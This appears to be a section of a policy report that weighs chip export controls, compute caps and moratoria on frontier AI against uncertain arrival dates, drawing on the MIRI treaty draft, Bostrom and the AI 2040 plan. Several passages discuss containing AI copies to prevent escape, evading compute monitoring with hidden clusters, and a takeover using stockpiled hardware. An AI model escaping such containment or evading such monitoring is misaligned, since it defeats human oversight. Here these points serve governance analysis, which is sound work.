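The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* similarly argues that controls could give the United States a real advantage if transformative AI arrives in two or three years, but could be counterproductive if it takes a decade or more. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns that by 2035 the controls may have backfired by giving China a reason to build a chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

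An export control can stop working without backfiring. If China becomes self-sufficient in chips in 2038 and would have done so anyway, the controls are worth nothing after 2038, but they have not harmed the American position in chips. A(T), in the expression from the previous section, has then fallen to zero. It falls below zero only if the controls made China's chip industry better than it would otherwise have been.

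Even if the controls never backfire in this way, they do other harm that grows with time. American companies lose revenue each year. The International Center for Law & Economics also worries that as China comes to depend less on Taiwanese chips, a war over the island would hurt China less, while the United States would still need those chips. Nobody knows how large this effect is, but if it raised the risk of war by half a percentage point a year, which is too small to measure, the added risk would come to about 10% over twenty years.

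### Would China have done it anyway?

China's treatment of the H200 is the best evidence that it would have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls. When Washington offered to license the chip, Beijing approved only some imports, with conditions that protected its push for self-reliance, even though the H200 was better than domestic chips. China's lithography ambitions also predate the controls, since Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was founded more than twenty years ago to build Chinese lithography machines.

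This shows what the Chinese government wants, but Chinese AI developers would mostly rather buy from Nvidia. A ban forces them to buy from Huawei, which gains revenue and learns from demanding customers. Phenomenal World (2025) judges the restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The controls on machines, by contrast, slow Huawei down by limiting how many chips SMIC can make for it and how good those chips are. They also help Chinese toolmakers by sending them customers that would rather buy from ASML, but those toolmakers are much further behind ASML than Huawei is behind Nvidia.

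Some of the American lead might survive even if China catches up in the late 2030s. The old chips would hardly matter by then. If the world's computing power grew by 30% a year, far more slowly than it does now, chips installed by 2035 would make up only about 7% of the total in 2045, even if they all still worked. A lasting lead would have to come from advantages that compound, such as AI that helps design better chips or foreign customers who are used to American systems. How much of the lead would survive is very uncertain, because ten years is a long time in AI and a lead in models is easier to copy than a lead in factories.

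One economic objection to the controls applies whenever transformative AI arrives. Chips are capital goods, which tend to go wherever they earn most, so a ban does more to raise their price in the target country than to keep them out. If AI spreads gradually, the countries that gain most may be those that use it best, whoever makes the chips. But a control that is partly evaded can still be costly to its target. Russia kept exporting oil under sanctions, but in 2024 and 2025 it had to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price. Chips should be easier to control than oil, since TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and ASML makes all the EUV machines. Owning chips also matters more than the objection implies. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many AI workers, even if their models are equally good. And a company that rents its chips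 abroad can lose access to them, as the November rule showed.

These replies are strong if transformative AI arrives before 2035. For later dates, even supporters of the controls disagree. Some accept that China will probably have caught up substantially in chipmaking, while others expect worse chipmaking machines to keep its chips scarcer and more expensive into the 2040s.

### What to keep and when to change course

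Controls on chipmaking machines are the most likely to be worth keeping if transformative AI arrives late. They have lasted longest, and they slow the growth of a Chinese chip industry that would make the other controls useless. They take a long time to have an effect, but that matters little if AI is twenty years away. They could also keep the supply of new chips easier to count, which would help a US-China deal to halt AI development. Their weakness is that they depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The Dutch company ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales in China, so the Dutch government has a reason to leave the arrangement, and that reason gets stronger with each year of lost business.

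Of the export controls, the ban on finished chips is the most likely to become harmful. Once Chinese chips are nearly as good and plentiful as Nvidia's, the ban will deny China very little while still protecting Huawei from competition. Selling older chips before then also has a drawback because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out, H200 sales let China develop better frontier models. This drawback is serious if transformative AI arrives in 2029 but small if it arrives in 2045. Sales would also expose Huawei to only limited competition, because Beijing can keep protecting it by restricting imports.

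As long as Chinese laboratories depend on rented American chips in Malaysia or Thailand, Washington can cut them off in an emergency. Restricting access now slows them immediately but also encourages them to stop depending on those chips before an emergency comes. That is a good trade if the decisive years are 2027 to 2030 and probably a bad one if they are in the 2040s. Strict licensing could also lead the five added countries to buy Chinese hardware once it is good enough, which would give Huawei an export market.

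A government unsure when transformative AI will arrive could keep the strict rules for now and plan to revise them, but only some of their effects are reversible. China will keep any industry the ban helped to create, even if Washington later lifts the ban.

Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, judges the controls by China's chipmaking capability, the quality of its AI models and its share of the AI infrastructure market. The clearest sign that the ban on finished chips is no longer useful would be Chinese developers choosing domestic chips when they are free to buy Nvidia's at a similar price. Purchases made under Beijing's import limits would not show this. Sales of Huawei systems in countries that can buy from both American and Chinese suppliers would be better evidence, unless Chinese subsidies explain them.

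A sign that China had overcome the machine controls would be a Chinese factory using Chinese EUV machines to make chips in volume, with few defects and at a competitive cost. A prototype or a single phone chip would not be enough. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made processor than the controls were supposed to allow, but three years later Moonshot was still relying on American chips abroad. Good chips made without EUV would be just as important a sign, because China may succeed by another method.

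The United States will probably learn of major Chinese advances late. CSIS expects China to hide them, which could delay their discovery by one or two years. If officials wait for proof before they review the ban on finished chips, the ban could protect Huawei from foreign competition during those years.

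## Compute caps

A compute cap limits how much computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Unlike export controls, which limit who can get advanced chips, it also applies to companies in the country that imposes it. Caps are set in arithmetic operations (FLOP), but the danger comes from what the finished system can do, and developers get more capability out of each operation every year. A fixed cap therefore allows increasingly capable systems, even if everyone obeys it. This may be tolerable for a few years, but if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, the cap could be worthless long before then.

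### What a cap counts and who checks it

The compute used to train a model, measured in operations, depends mostly on the model's size and the amount of training data, so a developer can estimate it before the run starts. Nobody can predict the model's capabilities as reliably, which is the main reason to cap compute instead. Another reason is that large runs need thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies make and which inspectors can count.

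One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. For permitted runs above 10^22, developers would have to submit their code, their data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would then have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. By 2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations, so the treaty would come close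 to a full halt on frontier training.

To make the ban enforceable, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into registered facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24, so a small unregistered cluster could not easily break the ban. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of under 100 to be difficult to find.

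The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes much looser caps: 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report to a regulator once they reached 10^25 operations or 10^18 per second. Aguirre counts nearly every computation that could have affected a model's output, so the total for a small model trained on a larger one's answers includes the larger one's total. He would also build enforcement into the chips. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep working, and the authority could check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

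Other treaty proposals would set caps between these two or below them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two that would let only a joint international laboratory exceed the cap, which is 10^23 operations in one and 10^24 in the other.

### How a fixed cap wears off

Suppose better methods let developers reach the same capability with g times fewer operations each year. After t years, a cap of C operations permits a system that would have taken

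C × g^t

operations with the original methods. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to C ÷ g^t.

Scher and colleagues use g = 3, a historical average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The table also includes a slower case.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Increase in what a fixed cap permits after 5 years | After 20 years | What a cap of 10^24 must fall to in 20 years to hold capability constant |
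|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32-fold | 1 million-fold | 10^18 |
| 3 | 243-fold | 3.5 billion-fold | 3 × 10^14 |
| 6 | 7,776-fold | 3.7 million billion-fold | 3 × 10^8 |

A single H100 performs 3 × 10^14 operations in about a third of a second. No inspector could enforce a limit that low.

Starting with a much lower cap would delay a given capability by only a few years. Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, but at g = 3, MIRI's cap would take 6.3 years to permit the capability that Aguirre's permits at the start. At g = 6, it would take less than four years.

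How long a cap lasts depends on how far it starts below the compute needed for transformative AI. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI would take 10^29 operations with today's methods. At g = 3, MIRI's cap would hold for ten and a half years and Aguirre's for about four. For MIRI's cap to hold until the end of 2044, transformative AI would have to take about 4 × 10^32 operations with today's methods.

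Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations may already be too high to restrict much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models would have been legal under the cap, unless Aguirre's broader way of counting adds a great deal. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that clusters too small for a treaty to monitor might soon be dangerous, or already are. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

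The worry is still reasonable. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year, which is fewer than the 10,000 that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to be able to find. A country that hid such a cluster would still need Anthropic's methods, which are secret now but probably won't stay secret for twenty years.

### When ordinary computers pass the limit

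Hardware gets cheaper while methods improve. According to Aguirre, the price of a given amount of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $2,000, the price of a good home computer, around 2041. Under MIRI's treaty, governments would then have to either inspect households or raise the threshold.

This calculation leaves out improvements in methods. Scher and colleagues point out that to limit capability to the same degree, countries would also have to cut the size of the smallest cluster they monitor to a third each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 in about two and a half years.

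If hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve, a $2,000 computer running for two years could train a model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 by about 2033 if g = 3, or 2031 if g = 6. With cheaper hardware alone, this would not happen until about 2053. These dates are rough, because a home computer might have too little memory for a large model, however fast it calculates, and people could also link many computers together. But the two-decade gap shows that how long a cap stays effective depends mainly on training methods and much less on chip prices.

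### Whether methods will keep improving this fast

Threefold progress every year for twenty years is hard to believe. It would mean that matching a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take only 3 × 10^14. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 3 × 10^14 operations would train a one-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 tokens, less text than a short novel. Progress will probably slow well before that point, but a cap can also become useless long before then.

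Some past progress also depended on growing compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A developer gets the larger reduction only if its runs can keep growing, which a cap would prevent. Estimates of g from years when compute grew rapidly may therefore be too high for a world with a cap.

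Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In another of his invented examples, a yearly gain of about 3-fold becomes 2.5-fold when compute is fixed. Compounded over twenty years, that reduces the erosion of the cap from 3.5 billion-fold to 91 million-fold, which still leaves the cap useless by the end. Aguirre cites the same 2.5-fold rate for image recognition and concedes that a compute limit would not be useful for very long if that rate applied to the most capable systems.

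Small experiments suggest a lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, progress was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han tested only the first stage of training, on fairly easy questions, and leading companies probably have better methods than the public ones. Still, a research ban that covered model designs but not data would miss most of the progress they measured.

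The newest evidence from the companies points toward faster progress. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models by their error in predicting text they had not seen. Since early 2026 this error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute also lowers the error, so the sevenfold acceleration cannot be converted directly into a value for g. But together with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, it suggests that a constant historical average is too low for the next few years.

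Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that a cap could slow the search for better methods. MIRI's and Aguirre's training caps would slow it only partly, because they limit the size of each run but let developers do thousands of smaller ones. A company that could no longer build larger models might even move chips from large runs to experiments and find better methods sooner.

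A late arrival would be evidence about g. If transformative AI has not appeared by 2040 even though nobody restricted AI, methods have probably improved by much less than sixfold a year, and a cap would last longer than the bottom row of the table implies. But if a missing idea caused the delay, g could stay low for years and then jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone made training 7.2 times as efficient. A larger jump in 2044 could make a cap ineffective after it had seemed safe for fifteen years.

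### What the repairs would cost

The most direct fix is to lower the ceiling as methods improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but either the United States or China could veto the change after thirty days. At g = 3, the ceiling has to fall by two thirds every year. After a little over four years it reaches 10^22, the level below which MIRI's draft now leaves developers alone. After eight and a half years it forbids a training run that one H100 could finish in a day. By then it would restrict university research and small companies, and each exception for medical AI or self-driving cars would add another kind of training that inspectors must distinguish from the forbidden kind. A lower ceiling also would not affect models people have already downloaded.

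Governments could instead limit the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues would allow the treaty's council to cap annual production, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. AI chips last only a few years, so such a limit would take effect fairly quickly. The limit would also make it harder to abandon the treaty and build a dangerous system before anyone can respond. But the chips that train models also run them, so a tight limit held for twenty years would deny people much of the medical, scientific and commercial use of AI. Better methods would still let the same chips train more capable systems each year, though developers would have less computing power to find those methods.

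A third repair is to restrict research itself. MIRI's draft would restrict work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered clusters, and on designing better AI chips. Monitored training runs could use only approved techniques. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, perhaps hundreds of them critical. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but see no other way to stop capability from growing under a cap.

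The restrictions would have to be extremely effective. For a fixed cap to loosen by no more than a factor of ten in twenty years, methods could improve by only 12% a year, compared with 200% at g = 3. Twenty years of enforcement would also prevent useful discoveries and considerably restrict academic freedom. Millions of people already know the basics of AI, and small groups working on unfamiliar approaches with ordinary hardware would be the hardest to find.

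AI has made this fix harder since MIRI wrote the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do research that would bring superintelligence much closer. By October 2026, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. A ban on research would therefore have to cover research by existing models as well as by people. Inspectors can fairly easily tell whether a data center is training a new model, but they would have to look at an existing model's work to tell whether it is designing a better training method.

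The last option is to limit capability directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham examined. Each company would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Better methods would not weaken such a limit as they weaken a compute cap, because a method that lowers the loss brings the company closer to the limit, just as extra compute would. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system.

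Broader measures could fill some of this gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its compute. To verify such figures, outsiders would need access to company secrets for decades, and they would have to replace the tests as systems changed. No one can fully test a system until it has been trained, and Aguirre warns that developers who have spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it. These measures would also miss secret projects, which would not submit to testing.

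Compute thresholds could still help regulators decide whom to test. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models. Since June 2026 the company has proposed 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider capability and the speed of AI research as well. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of progress at g = 3. But governments can set a reporting threshold well below the level they fear, because setting it too low creates some paperwork for developers, whereas setting a ban too low stops useful work.

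If transformative AI might arrive in 2029, a cap could give governments time to prepare the other measures. If it arrived in the 2040s, governments would need working tests of capability by the early 2030s, when home computers could begin to match the training runs of 2026. If they relied on a cap until then and had nothing to replace it, they would be left with a measure that was about to stop working, and chips would no longer be easy to count.

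## Moratoria on frontier AI

A moratorium halts the development of AI beyond a set level of compute or capability. Some proposals would begin the halt now. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban large training runs, stopping most frontier development soon after the treaty took effect. Other proposals would halt development only once AI reaches a dangerous ability, such as doing AI research without people. A managed slowdown lets development continue under a ceiling that governments raise in steps.

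### Why the start date matters

If AI would otherwise become dangerous in 2045, a halt to frontier work in 2027 would prevent no catastrophe for eighteen years, because nobody could have built a dangerous system in that time anyway. People would keep the 2027 models but lose any benefits that better ones would have brought to medicine, science and ordinary work. The halt would delay the danger, since researchers would get no closer to it, but a halt of the same length starting in 2044 would delay it about as long and let safety researchers spend that time on systems much like the dangerous ones. An early halt is also more likely to collapse before it is needed. At the 5% yearly risk of collapse used earlier, a halt that began in 2027 would have a 40% chance of lasting until 2045.

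The burden a halt imposes depends largely on what it covers. If nobody can build superintelligence for eighteen years, a ban on superintelligence alone imposes little burden during that time beyond inspections. The burden is much greater if the halt also stops systems that people would have used in the meantime, as MIRI's proposed halt would.

### Bostrom's model of the best delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long people should wait before launching superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that if it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the only choice is between launching now and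 never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk of catastrophe, which is true for any risk below 97%.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay, in years, is:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g). The yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table shows the formula's results for several inputs.

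| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With each year of waiting, 2.5% of people lose their chance at the longer life. Another year is worth waiting only if safety work during that year raises the chance of success by more than 2.5% of its current value. Waiting gains too little if safety research is very slow, and little waiting is needed if it is very fast. The longest delays are justified when the initial risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

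Discounting the future lengthens the best delay because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year raises the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, discounting has the opposite effect, and the best delay drops to 6.7 years. Bostrom finds that people who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer.

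Bostrom's case for a late pause comes from a more detailed model in which the pace of safety research changes. He assumes moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have AGI, they can test it and use it for safety research. He assumes this makes progress very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, followed by moderate progress for several years and very little after that. In most of his scenarios the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists, and in many of them it is also best to reach AGI sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, a halt from 2027 to 2045 would come before AGI, when each year of pause improves safety less than it would just after AGI arrives.

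A late arrival could still justify a longer pause at the end of development. Bostrom notes that if AGI takes several decades, medicine might greatly reduce deaths from aging before it arrives, so fewer people would die during a pause. If people knew that the rate of decline with age would soon fall by 90%, he thinks a delay of 50 years might make sense.

The short delays in the table depend heavily on the assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% yearly risk of death. Deaths are concentrated in old age, and Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day is about 0.75% of humanity a year. With the actual death rate, which would rise slowly as today's population aged, the best delay for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year is about ten years rather than eight months. If we also apply the 3% discount rate and assume that life after success is twice as good, the best delay is about two years. So Bostrom's conclusion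 that long waits are rarely best can still hold with the actual death rate, but only under other debatable assumptions.

### Whether only people now alive should count

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but including them changes the answer far more than any adjustment to the death rate. Suppose all that matters is that humanity survives, so individual deaths don't count against waiting, and that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. If the risk from AI is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years, according to a 2021 model by Binder that Bostrom cites. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be right if they reduce the risk of extinction.

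Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist can still object. Many people want their country, their culture or humanity itself to outlast them, and would not trade that survival for a chance at a longer life. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young care about their elders just as the old care about their grandchildren, but this doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue.

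The result also depends heavily on the gain of 1,360 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. Bostrom gives reasons for putting extra weight on the worst off, which shortens the delay, but a government that launched early on that basis would be risking the lives of young people who would rather wait. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

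### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of a managed slowdown. It describes what they think the United States and China should do and what they predict would follow. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In 2029 the two governments agree to stop racing and temporarily halt work on more capable AI. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. Companies must publish all their AI research, so dozens of them catch up with the leaders. Each country also places computing power where the other could destroy it, so each can punish the other for cheating.

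Development resumes in the early 2030s. The two governments raise a common ceiling on capability together, according to Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Existing companies still train the models and sell them worldwide. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Millions and later billions of AI copies then work on making AI safe, under constant watch in data centers built to prevent their escape. Around 2040, when researchers are very confident that these systems are aligned, people give them control over a few matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after, though Alexander would let the AIs wait until 2100 if they needed to.

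The economy grows throughout and more than doubles in some years. Each American receives a yearly dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. The plan depends politically on this growth, because it gives voters and both governments a reason to stay in the deal.

The paper also describes a longer shutdown, "Plan S", which would stop the development of stronger AI altogether, perhaps for decades. Its authors take Plan S seriously, and one of them told a critic in an online discussion that it "might even be better than Plan A". They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect a full stop to break down before anyone has used the time to make AI safe.

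### How long such a deal would last

Alexander compares the deal with nuclear arms control. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander also thinks that either side could hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret project using them might reach superintelligence in a little over a decade. For both reasons, he wants the deal to achieve its purpose within ten or twenty years.

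Supporters of Plan S reply that a decade of hurried research may not be enough. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Soares hopes that attempting Plan A would produce enough evidence of danger for leaders to switch to Plan S. Another critic, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks a serious pause could last a century, and that the great powers might by then be on as good terms as France and Germany are now.

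*AI 2040* puts the chance that its proposed deal collapses or is badly weakened within ten years at about 48%, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening at all. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. That is a fair criticism of the plan's prospects, but the 48% estimate already assumes that both governments have signed. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a deal signed in 2029 would have about a 35% chance of being intact in 2045.

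### If progress slowed by itself

Plan A adapts better to a late arrival than a fixed halt would, at least in its middle years. If AI were still far below the plan's capability ceiling in 2035, the ceiling would not restrict anyone, and the long pause at the level of human genius would not start until some system reached that level. The deal's other parts would still have drawbacks. Companies would lose their trade secrets and have less reason to invest in research. Two governments would control the world's supply of advanced chips, and the first halt in 2029 would have stopped harmless systems.

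The deal would also lose the economic growth that is supposed to sustain it, because a dividend of $1.6 million is possible only if AI can do most white-collar work. Without the dividend, voters would be asked to accept inspections and restrictions for a danger that still had not arrived. A secret project would also have five more years to catch up, though it would face the same technical obstacles as everyone else.

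Alexander concedes that if AI is heading only for modest innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but thinks carrying out Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. An Astral Codex Ten reader complained that neither Plan A nor Plan S says enough about what to do if AI's ability to improve itself stalls. Plan A could meet this objection with a clause that relaxed the controls if AI fell well short of the forecast. But any government that wanted to leave would be tempted to invoke the clause, and a stall caused by a missing idea could end without warning.

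*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for a fixed period of twenty years while they build national regulators and an international system of oversight. They would ban AI that improves other AI or can break out of its surroundings, and would license powerful models. A pause that began in 2027 would end in 2047. If the danger arrived in 2045, the pause would cover only its first two years unless governments renewed it. Less capable AI would remain legal, so the benefits lost in the early years would depend on how broadly regulators interpreted the bans.

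### What happened to earlier moratoria

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. They had no agreement on inspections, and each could leave when it wished. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The halt ended after less than three years, when the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing in September 1961. The United States resumed two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever exploded, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year. In 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but they kept testing underground.

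Biologists managed an orderly pause in some genetic research in the 1970s. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the pause. They let most of the work resume with precautions matched to its risk, and the US government turned these precautions into official guidelines in 1976. The pause lasted about seven months for most experiments. It was narrow, no industry depended on the paused work, and the scientists it affected had asked for it themselves.

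AI researchers have been much less united. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, about 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future and about 38% preferred faster progress.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a process to review proposals for such experiments. The pause outlasted the other two because one government controlled the money, but it did not bind private laboratories or other countries. The dispute over this research continued, and in 2025 the government stopped funding much of it again.

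None of these halts lasted four years, but none was meant to last twenty, and three cases are too few to estimate how often halts fail. They are still relevant to whether a halt should come now or later. The biologists could finish in months because they knew which experiments worried them and what they needed to decide. A halt on frontier AI that began in 2027 to address a danger expected in 2045 would be more like the nuclear halt, because rivals would have strong reasons to prepare for its end.

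### What builds up during a halt

The Soviet tests of 1961 took months of preparation, which the moratorium had not forbidden. AI developers could also prepare during a halt. Suppose hardware kept getting 30% cheaper each year. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a third each year, which is slow by recent standards. The same budget would then buy a training run about 2,000 times as effective after ten years, and about 900,000 times as effective after eighteen. If governments then lifted the halt, AI could make a decade or more of normal progress within months, and people would have had no practice with the systems in between. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. In his extreme case, the halt lasts until someone can build superintelligence on consumer hardware.

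An early halt gives the stock of chips more years to grow. Ord has suggested restricting chipmaking equipment to limit that stock. The critic who wanted a century's pause would go further and destroy the factories that make advanced chips, the lithography machines and much of the existing stock. If the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give diplomats time to revive it. A Plan A author called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more powerful if the rest had been destroyed. The critic answered that chips mostly fail after about five years of use and that spies would probably find the project. Nobody disputed that stock markets would crash. If the danger were twenty years away, governments would be destroying an industry long before they knew whether they had to.

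Plan A lets AI capability rise so that less of the new hardware is held in reserve. But under the plan, the economy produces enormous numbers of chips and robots while AI stays at the human level. If someone broke the deal in 2038 with a better method, they could run it on that hardware immediately. A managed slowdown therefore makes the jump in capability smaller but leaves more equipment that could be used in a takeover.

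### Waiting for proof of danger

Supporters of an early halt have a strong reply to all these drawbacks because nobody can know when transformative AI will arrive. A government that waits for proof that AI is dangerous may get that proof from a system it can no longer stop. The AI Futures Project wants something like Plan A soon because it doesn't know how much time remains. A mistaken halt would lose the world some years of progress, but a government that mistakenly waits may lose everything, so even a modest chance of early danger can justify a halt that turns out to have been unnecessary.

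This argument is much stronger for a short halt than for a long one, and it assumes that researchers would use the time well. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. Anthropic limited access to that model in 2026 because of its hacking ability. Larsen replied that Plan A calls for rapid progress up to the level of top human experts and a pause only then. He was conceding much of Tabarrok's point about early halts, although a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to set up regulators.

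Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes that both sides agree in advance on signs that would justify a slowdown. His examples include unemployment above 25% and AI-assisted super-pandemics. People who expect little from AI could accept the bargain because they think the signs will never appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor it, since developers have already crossed many supposed red lines. Buterin's examples may also come too late. Alexander estimates that the equipment to verify a US-China deal would take one or two years to prepare, and AI could go from automating AI research to superintelligence in less time.

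Tying a halt to an earlier sign, such as AI doing most AI research, would leave more time but could cause a false alarm. Many people who expect transformative AI in the 2040s accept that AI may fully automate AI research soon. If that happened in 2027 and the danger came in 2045, the halt would begin eighteen years early, which is what waiting for a sign was meant to prevent.

Voluntary pauses by individual companies are unlikely to be enough. Bostrom sees some appeal in a pause by the leading developer, because it requires no new state powers and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months long. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace.

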